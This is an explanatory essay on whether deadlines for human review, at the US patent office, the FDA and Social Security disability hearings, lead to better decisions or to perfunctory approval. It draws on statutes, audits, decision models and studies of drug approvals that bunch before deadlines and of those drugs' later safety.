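# Deadlines for human review: whether they improve decisions or encourage perfunctory approval

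## What a review deadline is and how the quality of a review is measured

A review deadline is a date by which a reviewer must decide a case. Drug regulators, patent offices, courts, banks and audit firms work to such dates, or to related rules about how many hours a case may take and how many cases a person must finish. Legislators and managers set these rules because delay does harm. The political scientists Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues recall in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* that, from the 1970s to the 1990s, critics of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) complained about how slowly it approved drugs rather than about the drugs it rejected. The opposing worry is that a reviewer who is short of time reads less and approves what a closer reading would have stopped. The same worry has arisen more recently where software proposes a decision and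 a person must give sign-off, a recorded approval that the decision needs to take effect.

"Deadline" and "quality" each have several parts, and much of the evidence on this question makes sense only when we consider those parts separately.

### Three kinds of time limit

A time limit is any rule that restricts how long a reviewer may take. It can be a deadline, which counts from the day a case arrives; a time budget, which is the working hours an office allows a reviewer for one case; or a volume target, which is the number of cases a reviewer must finish in a month or a year. The United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) uses all three, which makes it a convenient example for distinguishing them.

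The office employs about 8,900 examiners. An examiner searches earlier patents and scientific papers for evidence that a claimed invention is old or obvious, then sends the applicant a first written decision with reasons. The applicant can argue against the decision or amend the application, and the examiner decides again.

A statute sets the deadlines, and the office reprints it in its examining manual under *2730 Applications Filed on or After May 29, 2000; Grounds for Adjustment* (2024). The office should send its first decision within 14 months of filing, answer each later reply within four months, and issue the patent within three years, not counting certain delays, such as those the applicant requests.

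Patent examiners also have a separate time budget for each application. The Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of the US Congress, reports in *Intellectual Property* (2025) that this budget averages 20 hours, about half of which can go to searching for earlier work. The industry blog Patent Progress gave a figure of 19 hours in 2018. The budget varies with the technology and the examiner's seniority. The same examiner might get 16.6 hours for a fishing lure and 27.7 for a satellite communication system.

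The office awards points, called counts, toward the volume target. A first decision earns 1.25 counts, and later steps earn up to 0.5 each. Each examiner's goal depends on their seniority, the technology, and how many hours they spent examining, excluding time spent on activities such as training.

A time budget and a volume target are nearly the same rule in different units. If a manager gives somebody 40 hours a week and expects two finished files, the time budget is in effect 20 hours per file. A deadline doesn't fix the hours of work in this way, because a file spends most of the time between arrival and decision waiting in a queue. Squires (2026), the director of the USPTO, testified that the average wait for a first decision was 22.2 months in February 2026. The USPTO's *Patents data at a glance* defines this wait as the time from the filing date to the day the office mails the decision,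 so the figure measures elapsed time rather than work. At roughly 2,000 working hours a year, 22 months is about 3,700 working hours, and the examiner spends about 20 of those, or half of one percent, on the file.

So a shorter deadline may not reduce reading time. If the office hired enough people to bring the wait down to 14 months, every file could still get its 20 hours. If it asked its current examiners to finish more files, they would have to take the time from other duties or from the hours they spend on each file. The office has lately taken this second course. According to GAO's *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office*, published in November 2026, it now requires examiners to review more applications and has cut their training. The backlog of unexamined applications fell from about 838,000 in January 2025 to about 756,000 in August 2026, yet the average wait for a final decision rose by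 11 percent over that period. Anyone who looked only at the waiting times would wrongly conclude that examiners were under less time pressure.

A time limit is binding when it makes reviewers spend less time than they otherwise would. Carpenter and colleagues give the example of a dean who forbids professors to spend more than 30 minutes on a term paper. The rule has little or no effect if professors were spending 15 minutes anyway, but it may halve their reading time if they were spending an hour. Only a binding limit can cause the harm that critics fear or the benefit that supporters expect from haste. The patent office's 14-month deadline seems unlikely to be binding, since the office misses it by eight months on average.

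Carpenter and colleagues define a deadline more narrowly, as a target date combined with a penalty for missing it. Everyday usage is looser, and keeping the date and the penalty separate is useful because some dates carry a heavy penalty and others almost none. Part of that penalty is what happens to the case itself.

### What happens when the time runs out

The default on expiry is what happens to a case if nobody decides it in time. There are four main possibilities:

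- The application succeeds, so that silence counts as approval.
- The application fails, so that silence counts as refusal.
- The case moves up to somebody else, such as a supervisor or a court.
- Nothing happens, and the case goes on waiting.

American drug law has had two such deadlines. Congress set one in the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which it passed after a poisonous solvent in a liquid medicine had killed more than 100 people. The Act required a manufacturer to file an application, with reports of its safety tests, before selling a new drug. The application took effect on the sixtieth day after filing unless the Secretary of Agriculture, whose department then housed the FDA, acted first. To give his staff more time to study the application, he could postpone that date, up to 180 days from filing, by notifying the applicant in writing. He could also refuse the application,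 but only after giving notice and offering a hearing. The grounds for refusal included too little information to judge the drug's safety, but not too little time to review the application.

Under this rule, a drug could reach pharmacies without anyone having judged it safe. The agency could postpone a drug with just a letter, so the rule was less reckless than it sounds. But stopping a drug was still the agency's job, and it had many applications to handle. The FDA's own history, *Part III*, reports over 6,000 new drug applications in the first nine years and 13,000 by 1962.

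After thalidomide, a sedative that the FDA had never approved, caused severe deformities in thousands of newborns abroad, the U.S. Congress reversed the default in the *Drug Amendments of 1962*. Nobody could now sell a new drug without an approval in effect. Within 180 days of filing, or a longer period that both sides agreed on, the Secretary had to either approve the application or offer the applicant a hearing on whether it was approvable. If he did neither, he was late, but the drug stayed off the market. The harm from a missed deadline now fell on the manufacturer and on patients who might have benefited from a good drug, rather than on patients who might have taken an unexamined one.

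The 1962 statute is a poor natural experiment on defaults because it also required manufacturers to show that a drug worked, whereas the old test had covered only safety. Any change in approvals after 1962 combines the effects of the new default and the harder test.

When the FDA misses a review deadline for a tobacco product, the lapse apparently neither approves nor rejects the application. The law sets a target of 180 days for the scientific review of certain applications. Tobacco Reporter's *GAO Finds FDA Holding 130K Tobacco Applications to End 2025* (2026) describes an audit that counted nearly 132,000 applications still open at the end of 2025, after an average wait of 1,266 days. That average covers the whole wait, not only the scientific review, so it does not show how often the agency missed the target. The auditors could not determine this either, because the FDA's systems do not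 consistently record the necessary dates.

At the patent office, too, an application stays open when its review is late, but the law compensates the applicant by adding a day to any patent eventually granted for each day the office runs over. Crouch (2026) reports in *PTA Keeps Score* that the average extension had reached 296 days by December 2025, up from a low of about 120 in mid-2021. The extension doesn't directly penalize the examiner, but it hurts competitors, who must wait longer for the patent to expire.

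The default outcome when a deadline passes affects which mistakes lateness produces. Some permit laws still treat an application as approved if the office doesn't respond in time, so an overloaded office can let bad applications through without any reviewer approving them. This problem differs from reviewers signing without reading, and a remedy for one may not help with the other.

### Depth, accuracy and two kinds of error

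Depth of review is how much of the relevant evidence the reviewer examined. Accuracy is how often the reviewer's decision matches the one a full review would have produced. More depth usually improves accuracy, but an examiner may search for another five hours and only confirm what the first fifteen hours had shown.

A reviewer can make a false approval, which lets through a case that a full review would have refused, such as a patent on something engineers have used for decades, or a false refusal, which turns away a case that a full review would have approved. The two errors seldom do equal harm, and they are not equally easy to detect. When a regulator approves a dangerous drug, doctors eventually report the injuries, but when it refuses a good one, patients do not know whether they would have recovered with it.

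Because a reviewer can wrongly approve a case or wrongly reject one, the share of cases approved is a poor measure of how well the reviewer works. In an invented example, an office receives 1,000 applications, of which 600 deserve approval, and its reviewers have no binding time limit.

| | Full review would approve | Full review would refuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer approves | 500 (correct) | 60 (false approvals) | 560 |
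| Reviewer refuses | 100 (false refusals) | 340 (correct) | 440 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

The reviewers decide 840 of the first 1,000 cases correctly. The office then imposes a deadline, and approvals rise from 560 to 620 in the next 1,000 cases. The new approval rate of 62 percent doesn't show whether decisions got better or worse. The reviewers may be rubber-stamping applications. If all 60 extra approvals go to applications that should be refused, false approvals double to 120 and correct decisions fall to 780. But the deadline may instead have stopped reviewers from refusing sound applications over trifles. If all 60 go to sound applications, false refusals fall from 100 to 40 and correct decisions rise to 900.

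A third possible explanation for the same figure is that the applicants changed and the reviewers did not. If 690 of the new applications deserve approval instead of 600, and reviewers make each kind of mistake as often as before, approvals again come to about 620.

The approval rate can also stay the same while decisions get worse. Suppose that under the deadline reviewers make 60 more errors of each kind. They then approve 440 deserving cases and 120 undeserving ones, for a total of 560, the same as before, but they decide only 720 cases correctly.

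A rise in approvals under time pressure is a reason to look further. To tell whether the extra approvals were correct, someone has to find out which cases should have been approved.

### Yardsticks for the right answer

Outside an invented table nobody has a list of right answers, so researchers use substitutes. Each one tilts the result in its own way.

One substitute measure of quality is later harm. Carpenter and colleagues distinguish procedural quality, which is how diligently an agency worked, from outcome quality, which is whether errors or harms followed. They mostly measure outcome quality, by checking whether the manufacturer later withdrew an approved drug, whether its label needed major revision, and whether the FDA had to issue safety alerts. This comes close to what the public cares about, but it is biased because only an approved drug can injure anyone. A count of later harm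 would include some of the 60 false approvals in the table above and none of the 100 false refusals, and an agency that refused every drug would have a perfect record.

Reversal on appeal is easier to measure because courts and tribunals publish their decisions, but the parties choose which cases to fight. GAO cites research in which courts found about 40 percent of litigated patents invalid. The rate for patents in general is probably lower because, as the patent office points out, a firm accused of infringement will often pay for a licence when the patent is strong and go to court when it is weak. At the office's appeal board, roughly a third of the patents in trials that ended in fiscal year 2023 lost some or all of their claims, but challengers bring fewer than 1 percent of patents there.

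Researchers can also compare a decision with that of a second authority that had more time or money to decide the same question. Inventors often seek patents in several countries, for example, so one office's answer can serve as a check on another's. The appeal board's trials offer a similar check, because the challengers' lawyers can spend many more hours searching than an examiner could. When the patent office studied the patents that its board had overturned, it found that in most cases the examiner had never seen the earlier work on which the challenge relied. This suggests shallow search more than bad judgement. Comparing two authorities can be misleading if they apply different rules. An invention may qualify for a patent in one country but not in another, so two offices can disagree without either making a mistake.

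Re-reviewing a sample of decisions avoids the problem of who chooses to appeal, provided the sample is random. The patent office's quality assurance staff re-examine about 12,000 randomly chosen decisions a year, around 1 percent of the total. In fiscal year 2023 they judged that 84 percent complied with all four main legal requirements. Supervisors separately check at least eight decisions a year by each examiner, but they do not have to choose them at random, and one examiner told GAO that they chose which decisions to submit. The supervisors' check is also lenient because the office divides the number of errors by all the decisions the examiner issued, not just those checked. An examiner who issued a typical 140 decisions and made a clear error in all eight that were checked would have an error rate of 5.7 percent and pass, because the threshold is 6.49 percent.

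Re-review is biased, even with a random sample, because the people who do it usually work for the office they are grading. GAO found 41 random reviews whose outcome the quality assurance managers had later changed on the merits, 39 of them from non-compliant to compliant. These were a tiny fraction of all the reviews and cannot have moved the 84 percent much, but managers seldom reopened a favourable result, so overly lenient results stayed in the data.

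The last substitute comes closest to a known answer. An investigator adds cases whose correct outcome is certain to the ordinary queue, as airport security managers do when they insert images of weapons into the X-ray feed. The investigator then doesn't have to guess what a full review would have found. But planted cases must have a clear right answer, which many real cases lack. They therefore measure whether reviewers catch obvious defects, and may overrate reviewers who are poor at judging doubtful cases.

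The choice of measure can greatly change the result. The patent office's decisions look 84 percent correct in its own random re-review, but about 60 percent correct in the record of litigated patents. Most of that gap could come from which cases are litigated. Either figure alone is weak evidence of the office's real error rate. A change in the figure after a new time limit is better evidence that quality changed, as long as the measure's bias stayed the same. The evidence is stronger still if two measures with opposite biases move together.

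### A perfunctory approval and a quick correct one

An approval is perfunctory if the reviewer gives it without the examination that could have changed the answer, even if the answer is right. If a reviewer approved all 1,000 hypothetical applications without opening them, 600 of the approvals would be correct but still perfunctory. So a good outcome in a particular case doesn't show that the reviewer examined it properly.

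A quick review can still be thorough. If a pension claim depends only on the applicant's age, a clerk who looks at the birth certificate for ten seconds has examined all the relevant evidence. Experienced reviewers also need less time to do careful work. The patent office gives a junior examiner 30.2 hours for the fishing lure application and an examiner of the highest grade less than half that. Perhaps the senior allowance is too short, but the hours alone don't show that senior examiners approve applications without examining them.

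A careful reviewer would have noticed a defect in the file, and a perfunctory one would not. The clerk with the birth certificate would have noticed a date that was ten years too late, but a reviewer who opens nothing would have missed any defect. A single approval doesn't show which kind of review took place, because the file may have had no defect to find, so the evidence has to come from many decisions. The direct test is to plant defects in some files and see whether reviewers catch them. Reading times also help if somebody compares them across files, because a person who examines the evidence tends to take longer over a complicated case than a simple one, while a person who is only signing takes about as long over both. A log of which documents the reviewer opened before approving can show whether they opened any at all, but it is weaker as proof of diligence, since people who know about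 the log can open a document without reading it.

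## The argument that deadlines cause perfunctory approval

People who object to review deadlines tend to make one claim, that hurried reviewers wave cases through. The claim rests on four premises, and any of them can be false while the rest are true:

1. The time limit is binding, so reviewers spend less time on each case than they otherwise would.
2. With less time, they examine less of the relevant evidence.
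3. With less evidence, they approve more cases.
4. The extra approvals are worse than the average approval.

The US Social Security Administration employs about 1,500 administrative law judges, who hear appeals from people whose disability claims it has turned down. The agency set the judges a target of 500 to 700 decisions a year. In 2013 their union sued, arguing among other things that the target pushed judges toward granting benefits. A federal appeals court ruled against the union in 2015.

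### Whether the limit costs any reading

A judge who works 2,000 hours a year and meets the target has three to four hours for each case. Administrative Law Matters' *Administrative Independence and Decisional Autonomy* recounts that Judge Richard Posner, who wrote the court's opinion, accepted that beyond some point a higher quota makes a worker spend less time on each task. In a passage that the Wisconsin Law Journal (2015) printed, he imagined an order limiting disability hearings to 15 minutes and wrote that the quality of justice would be "dangerously diminished". He didn't have to decide whether the real target had gone that far, because he held that the law gave the judges no remedy for the side effects of a genuine production quota.

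A deadline doesn't necessarily reduce the time reviewers spend on each case, because they can work evenings, skip training or neglect other duties to meet it. An office can also miss the date, as the patent office does with its 14-month deadline. To refute the premise that deadlines shorten reviews, someone would need records showing that hours per case stayed the same after the deadline tightened. Counts of finished cases aren't enough, since reviewers may have finished more by working evenings.

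Even a binding limit may remove only hours in which the reviewer was learning little. Gao, Tortell and McClelland (2011), in *Dynamic Integration of Reward and Stimulus Information in Perceptual Decision-Making*, had five people make a simple visual judgement at moments the experimenters chose, up to two seconds after the image appeared. Accuracy climbed steeply at first and then levelled off. A case file takes hours rather than seconds, but accuracy could well follow a similar pattern, and a reviewer whose accuracy had levelled off could lose an hour without missing anything.

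Having less time can certainly make decisions much less accurate. Heitz (2014), in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, reviews more than a century of research and finds that slower choices are linked to greater accuracy in insects, rodents and primates. The dispute is about whether a given office's deadlines are tight enough to have this effect. The premise that deadlines make review shallower would be wrong for an office whose reviewers, given fewer hours, still examined the same evidence and caught the same share of planted defects. The evidence about the disability judges is thin. The union's president, Randall Frye, told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that judges had said they were not reviewing all the evidence, but this is second-hand and comes from a party to the lawsuit.

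### Whether haste favours approval

The premises so far give no reason to expect more approvals. A reviewer who has read less should make more mistakes, but presumably both false approvals and false refusals. Carpenter and colleagues suggest this in their theory of deadlines, in which spare time protects an agency against both errors. The third premise is the least obvious of the four, because equal rises in both errors would leave the approval rate unchanged.

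Haste can also push people away from their usual answer. *Investigating the origin and consequences of endogenous default options* describes an experiment in which people repeatedly chose between a safe option and a riskier one. The researchers varied the time pressure and which option people would choose most often. As time pressure rose, people increasingly took the safe option, regardless of which one they chose more often overall. For a reviewer, the safe answer might be to approve, if nobody complains about approvals, or to refuse, if an approved product could kill someone. The premise that tighter deadlines raise the approval rate is false for any office where the rate stays the same or falls under them, provided the mix of applications has not changed.

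### Bad approvals and hard cases

Even if approvals rise, and those given at the last minute turn out badly more often than the rest, the deadline may not be the cause. *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* (Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki, 2015) explains a similar pattern in laboratory data. More time should make people more accurate when an experimenter cuts them off at a time they did not choose. But in many experiments where people decide for themselves when to stop, the slower answers are less accurate, because people stop early when the evidence is clear and the cases still open late on are mostly close calls.

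Close calls would also collect near the end of an office's review period, and reviewers would get more of them wrong than easier cases even without a deadline. A fair test has to compare similar cases under different time limits, ideally assigned at random. If the extra approvals under shorter limits prove correct as often as the others, the fourth premise is false.

A deadline can improve an office's decisions overall even if the approvals it adds are wrong more often than existing ones. Suppose 5 percent of an office's existing approvals are wrong, and a new deadline adds approvals of which 20 percent are wrong. The other 80 percent are sound cases that reviewers used to refuse, so the office now decides more cases correctly. If wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals count equally, the extra approvals do net harm only when more than half of them are wrong.

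Carpenter and colleagues also describe how a deadline may cause harm without changing the decision. It may cut short an agency's communication with the people who have to act on the decision, so that a correct approval goes out with poor instructions.

### A careful reviewer with too little time

The drift-diffusion model, the standard model of how people decide from evidence that arrives bit by bit, offers an explanation of why shallow review would lead to approval in particular, without assuming that reviewers are lazy or timid. In the model, a person keeps a running total that rises when a piece of evidence favours one answer and falls when it favours the other, with random noise added. *Collective Decision-Making in Ideal Networks* (2014) describes a version that suits a time budget, in which the person compares the total with a single cut-off when the set time ends and chooses accordingly.

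Suppose that a file that deserves approval adds an average of one point an hour to the reviewer's total, and a file that deserves refusal subtracts an average of one. After T hours, the total is normally distributed with variance T and a mean of +T for good files and −T for bad ones. After four hours, the means are eight points apart and the standard deviation is two, so good and bad files are easy to distinguish. After fifteen minutes, the means are half a point apart and the standard deviation is also half a point, so the two distributions mostly overlap.

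The reviewer also knows from experience that 90 percent of files are good, and she thinks a false approval exactly as bad as a false refusal. She should therefore approve whenever a file is more likely to be good than bad. To find the cut-off, take a file whose total is x:

- The height of the curve for good files at x is proportional to exp(−(x − T)²/2T), and for bad files to exp(−(x + T)²/2T).
- Dividing the good curve by the bad one leaves exp(2x), because the squared terms cancel and so does T. A total of x is exp(2x) times as likely to come from a good file as from a bad one.
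- Before she opened the file, the odds that it was good were 9 to 1. They are now 9 × exp(2x) to 1.
- She approves when those odds are better than even, which means 2x > −ln 9, or x > −1.10.

Bogacz, Brown and colleagues give the same result in another form in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, and trace it to 1965 work by the psychologist Ward Edwards. In their version, the cut-off stays at zero and the total starts 1.10 points toward approval. They show that this rule makes the fewest errors possible in a fixed time.

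The reviewer refuses a file only if its score falls to −1.10 or lower, however long she has to review it. A bad file's score falls by an average of one point an hour. After one hour, bad files have a mean score of −1 with a standard deviation of 1, so 54 percent of them are still above −1.10 and she does not refuse them.

| Hours per file | Bad files approved | Good files refused | All files approved | All decisions correct |
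|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7% | 0.5% | 90% | 98.8% |
| 1 | 54% | 1.8% | 94% | 93.0% |
| 0.25 | 96% | 0.3% | 99% | 90.1% |

This reviewer uses all the time she has to read and draws the right conclusion from what she reads, but with 15 minutes per file she still approves 96 percent of the bad files. If she approved 1,000 files without opening any, she would get 900 right. Reading each one for 15 minutes raises that to about 901. Her approvals are not strictly perfunctory, because an alarming enough file could still lead her to reject it, but she rejects fewer than one file in a hundred.

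The fourth premise also holds here by a wide margin. Cutting review time from four hours to 15 minutes adds about 90 approvals per 1,000 files, about 88 of them false. The hours are invented units, with one hour defined as the time the average signal takes to grow as large as the noise, so the table is not a guide to how much time real reviewers need.

### When the same logic leads to refusal

If only 10 percent of files are good, the cut-off moves to +1.10 and every result reverses. The reviewer refuses 7 percent of good files with four hours, 54 percent with one hour and 96 percent with 15 minutes. Overall approvals fall from about 10 percent to 6 percent and then to under 1 percent.

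When there are equal numbers of good and bad files, the cut-off is zero, and haste causes errors without favoring approval or rejection. The reviewer misjudges 2 percent of each group with four hours and 31 percent with fifteen minutes, but she approves half the files however long she has.

The weight she puts on each error matters just as much. Suppose 90 percent of files are good, as before, but she considers a false approval nine times as bad as a false refusal. That cancels the 9-to-1 odds, so she approves only files with a total above zero. Her approvals then fall from 88 percent with four hours to 65 percent with 15 minutes, because most of the files she misjudges are good. So the third premise can't be true of all deadlines. It should hold where most applications deserve approval and reviewers don't greatly fear a false approval, but not where good cases are rare or a false approval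 could be disastrous.

### Reviewers who stop when they are sure

A time budget fixes the hours, but under a deadline or a volume target, reviewers usually have some choice about when to stop reading each file. The mathematics of that choice goes back to a test that George Barnard and Abraham Wald developed independently around the Second World War. The tester keeps sampling until the evidence for one answer passes a set level. For any given error rates, this test needs the fewest samples on average.

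In sequential sampling models, hurried people settle for less evidence before choosing. *Knowing When to Move* (2026) applies these models to behaviour in traffic and represents urgency as a required level of evidence that shrinks as time passes. Lowering that level makes decisions faster and less accurate, and it strengthens the effect of any initial bias. *Biased sequential sampling underlies the effects of time pressure and delay* simulated 50 subjects choosing between selfish and generous options, each with an initial bias toward the option they usually preferred. Lowering the required evidence made their choices more extreme in the direction of that bias, and the study's data from real people showed the same pattern.

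Linn and Lawley (2024) prove in *Hitting probabilities for fast stochastic search* that as the time before a decision shrinks toward zero, the probability that the decision agrees with the person's initial lean approaches 1, even if the evidence points the other way. Strong contrary evidence slows this convergence but doesn't prevent it. The theorem covers vanishingly short times, so by itself it doesn't show how large the effect is under the deadlines real offices use.

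The result in this literature most relevant to volume targets comes from Bogacz and colleagues, who consider someone who wants as many correct answers per hour as possible. Reading a case delays the next one, so if one answer is likely enough, or the cases follow each other quickly enough, the best policy is to give the likely answer without looking. With 90 percent good files and the evidence rates used above, by their formula the reviewer maximises correct answers per hour by approving every file unread whenever the gap between finishing one file and starting the next is shorter than about six hours. This reviewer only misses out on credit for a wrong answer, whatever damage it does to others, so a manager who rewards correct decisions per hour could get perfunctory approval from a rational employee.

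### How far people behave like the model

Gao and colleagues tested this kind of tilt by making one answer pay more than the other, which moves the ideal cut-off much as a difference in frequency does. As predicted, four of their five subjects leaned toward the better-paid answer, most strongly when they had to respond almost at once and less as they gained time. The fifth showed almost no lean. The effect was weaker than predicted, however. At the shortest times the subjects could not see any difference between the images, so they should always have picked the better-paid answer, but they often picked the other one. Real reviewers may therefore tilt less under extreme haste than the table suggests.

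The work of airport screeners and radiologists is closer to a reviewer's, because they look for a rare bad item and usually report finding nothing. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, searchers became much more willing to answer "nothing there", but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. In experiments in this field, the share of missed targets has risen from 10 percent to 30 or 40 percent simply because targets became rare.

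That supports half of the mechanism, the lean toward the common answer. The other half is that less time should strengthen the lean, but Caruso and colleagues found no significant effect of time, though they had expected one. In the model, the cut-off is about half a standard deviation from zero with four hours and more than two standard deviations from it with 15 minutes, so any real effect should be large. They suggest that experimenters who set strict time limits also tend to use simpler pictures, which would hide the effect. This problem can arise when comparing separate experiments. Gao and colleagues varied the time for the same people on the same task, so their result deserves more weight on this point, even with only five subjects.

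### The answer that is cheaper to give

The model leaves out the work of writing up a decision. One answer often takes less work to write up than the other, which gives a reviewer who is short of time a reason to prefer it whatever the file contains. Frakes and Wasserman, in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, point out that a patent examiner can allow an application with essentially no justification, while even a vague rejection takes longer to write. A weak rejection also invites a reply that the examiner must deal with later. For these reasons, and because the law presumes that an application is valid, they expect time pressure to bias examiners toward granting and not just cause random error.

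Because refusing a file takes more work than approving it, a short deadline can raise the approval rate even when good and bad files are equally common. Suppose half the files are good and the reviewer considers writing a refusal a fifth as bad as making an error. She then approves any file with at least a 40 percent chance of being good. She approves 51 percent of files when she has four hours for each, 55 percent when she has one hour, and 64 percent when she has a quarter of an hour. With less time she gathers less evidence, so many more files are uncertain enough for the extra work of refusing to change her decision.

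The disability judges' union made this argument about its own members. Legal News (2013) quoted its statement that many judges felt pressure to grant more claims because awards are simpler and quicker to write than denials. The union added in court that an approval can't be appealed, according to ABA Journal's *Posner ruling tosses Social Security judges' grievance claim*. But Frye said he had never awarded benefits to clear a case faster and could not name a judge who had. Posner observed in *Association of Administrative, et al v. Carolyn Colvin* (2015), on Justia, that the agency was under pressure to spend less on benefits and that the target was meant to speed up decisions, not increase grants. This addresses the agency's motives, but a target can still have unintended effects.

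The approval figures are harder for the union to explain. The agency set the target in 2007. Gaffin's *Appellate Judges and the Declining Rate of SSDI Approvals* reports that the share of appeals ending in approval fell from over 70 percent to around 50 percent between 2008 and 2014, while approvals by the agency's first-stage examiners rose slightly. The fall shows that other influences on the judges can easily outweigh any push from the target toward the answer that takes less work. The target may still have pushed them that way, because new judges and new training explain about a third of the fall, and approvals might have fallen further without the target.

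### Lateness is easier to see than error

Reviewers also answer to people who can see missed deadlines more easily than wrong decisions. A manager can list every overdue file the morning after the deadline. A wrong decision may never come to light, or may surface years later, when it may be hard to say who should have caught it. Carpenter and colleagues apply this argument to whole agencies. If a legislature ties an agency's future funding to meeting deadlines, as Congress did with the fees that drug makers pay the FDA, the punishment for lateness is quicker, more certain and easier to measure than the damage that bad decisions do to the agency's reputation.

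This imbalance helps explain why reviewers might spend too little time even when they care about being right. It doesn't by itself favour approval, since a hasty refusal meets the deadline just as well. Whether a rushed reviewer approves or refuses must depend on which answer is usual, which takes less work, or which error the reviewer would rather not be caught making. In drug review, the wish to avoid being caught in an error works against approval, because a false approval is easier to detect than a false refusal.

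## Drug approvals that cluster before a deadline, and their later safety

The FDA's fear of approving a dangerous drug makes it a difficult place to study perfunctory approval, but researchers can clearly compare its decisions before and after a change in its deadlines. For decades the agency faced few consequences for late reviews, until Congress gave it deadlines tied to funding in 1992.

### The user-fee deadlines

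The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the FDA charge drug makers fees and spend the money on reviewers. In return, the agency accepted goals that required it to decide nine in ten applications within 12 months for a standard drug or six months for a priority drug. A priority drug treats a condition with no satisfactory remedy or clearly improves on existing remedies. A 1997 law cut the time for standard drugs to 10 months.

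No law compels the FDA to meet the goals, as KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* noted in 2008. The pressure to meet them comes from the fees, which Congress has to renew every few years. Carpenter and colleagues estimated that tens of millions of dollars were at risk. By 2008, fees covered about half of the $680 million the agency spent on reviewing new drugs. An application stays open after its goal date passes, but it can no longer count toward the year's goals, so the staff have much less reason to hurry it.

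The average review fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. The 2001 average was still well above the ten-month goal, probably because the FDA can meet the goal by sending an application back, after which the company has to respond and wait again. Reviews could have become faster without reviewers spending less time on each application, because the fees paid for more reviewers, and the FDA's drug centre grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005. None of the studies of these deadlines measured hours per application, so the evidence that the deadlines were binding comes from the timing of decisions.

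### Approvals bunch before the date

Bunching is an unusual concentration of decisions just before a time limit. Carpenter and colleagues looked for it in 1,034 drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008, each with an active ingredient new to the American market. They measured it with hazards, where a hazard is the chance that something happens in a given month if it has not happened already. If 50 drugs are still under review when month six begins and the FDA approves 10 of them that month, the approval hazard is 20 percent. A hazard ratio is one hazard divided by another.

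For priority drugs, the paper reports a month-six hazard ratio of 0.057 before the law and 17.5 after it. These figures are reciprocals, as are the before and after figures for the other eleven months of the first year, so each pair appears to be a single comparison written in both directions. On that reading, a priority drug still pending at month six had about 17 times the approval hazard under the law that it would have had before, not the roughly 300 times that dividing one ratio by the other would suggest.

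The ratio is 2.1 in month four, 17.5 in month six, 11.1 in month seven and 1.5 in month eight. Part of the month-six ratio must reflect how rare six-month approvals used to be, so the pattern across months is better evidence of bunching.

Standard drugs offer a stronger test, because Congress moved their deadline.

| Month of review | Hazard ratio under the 12-month goal | Hazard ratio under the 10-month goal |
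|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 9 | 3.2 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 7.8 |
| 11 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| 12 | 11.7 | 3.8 |
| 13 | 2.9 | 6.4 |
| 14 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

When the goal moved from month 12 to month 10, the peak in approvals moved with it. There is no obvious reason the drugs would have become ready for approval two months sooner, so the deadline almost certainly affected when the FDA acted. The month-10 peak is less sharp, and the drop in months 11 and 12 could be due to chance.

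Reviewers can work carefully and still approve many drugs just before a deadline. To find out whether the deadline made the decisions worse, researchers had to follow the drugs after approval.

### What happened to the drugs afterwards

In 2008 Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that 14 percent of the drugs the FDA approved shortly before a deadline later left the market for safety reasons or gained a black-box warning, compared with 3 percent of other drugs. A black-box warning is the most serious warning that a US drug label can carry.

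The FDA then pointed out mistakes in the data. Carpenter admitted that his team had omitted four or five black-box warnings, but replied that the agency's records had missed many. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures for 1993 to 2005 as 15 percent of the 88 drugs approved soon before their deadlines and 5 percent of the 226 others.

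Those percentages come to about 13 drugs against 11. A gap that wide between the percentages would seldom arise by chance. But if four of the 13 did not belong in that group, the difference would no longer pass the usual 5 percent test of significance, so a dispute over four or five warnings could undermine the result.

In a 2012 paper, Carpenter and his co-authors repeated the analysis with 337 drugs and more controls. They adjusted for the disease each drug treated, its priority status, the number of existing drugs for that disease, the company's experience and the year. They compared drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with all the others. The near-deadline drugs had an odds ratio of 3.27 for a new black-box warning and 6.92 for a safety withdrawal. They also had about 70 percent more safety alerts.

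An odds ratio compares odds rather than probabilities. If 5 percent of ordinary drugs get a new black-box warning, the odds are 5 to 95, or 0.053. An odds ratio of 3.27 raises the odds to 0.172, which is a probability of 14.7 percent. The paper describes the result as 3.27 times the probability, which would be 16.4 percent. This error is small for rare events and grows as events become more common.

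A bigger problem is that the estimates are imprecise. The paper's standard errors imply a 95 percent range of roughly 1.2 to 8.7 for black-box warnings and 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals. The data therefore support some increase in risk, but its size is very uncertain.

The safety findings also don't establish what went wrong in the reviews. A withdrawal suggests that the FDA should perhaps have refused the drug. A new black-box warning suggests only that the original label was incomplete, and after a full review the FDA might have approved the same drug with a better label. Carpenter and colleagues lean toward inadequate labelling as the explanation, because the FDA settles the label at the end of the review, when time is shortest. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff worried about a rush to finalise labels. Carpenter's team also found that the agency took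 fewer drugs to its outside advisory committees once it had deadlines. Drugs approved just before the deadline seemed less likely than others to go to a committee, but that difference was statistically significant in only one of two models.

This is some evidence of shallower review. It is weaker evidence of false approval.

### The reply from the FDA's economists

In *Time Enough for Safety*, the FDA economists Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli disputed the finding. They wrote that the 2012 data contained several clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious confounders (other factors that could make near-deadline drugs look worse). With clean data and plausible controls, they found that the link was neither robust nor statistically significant.

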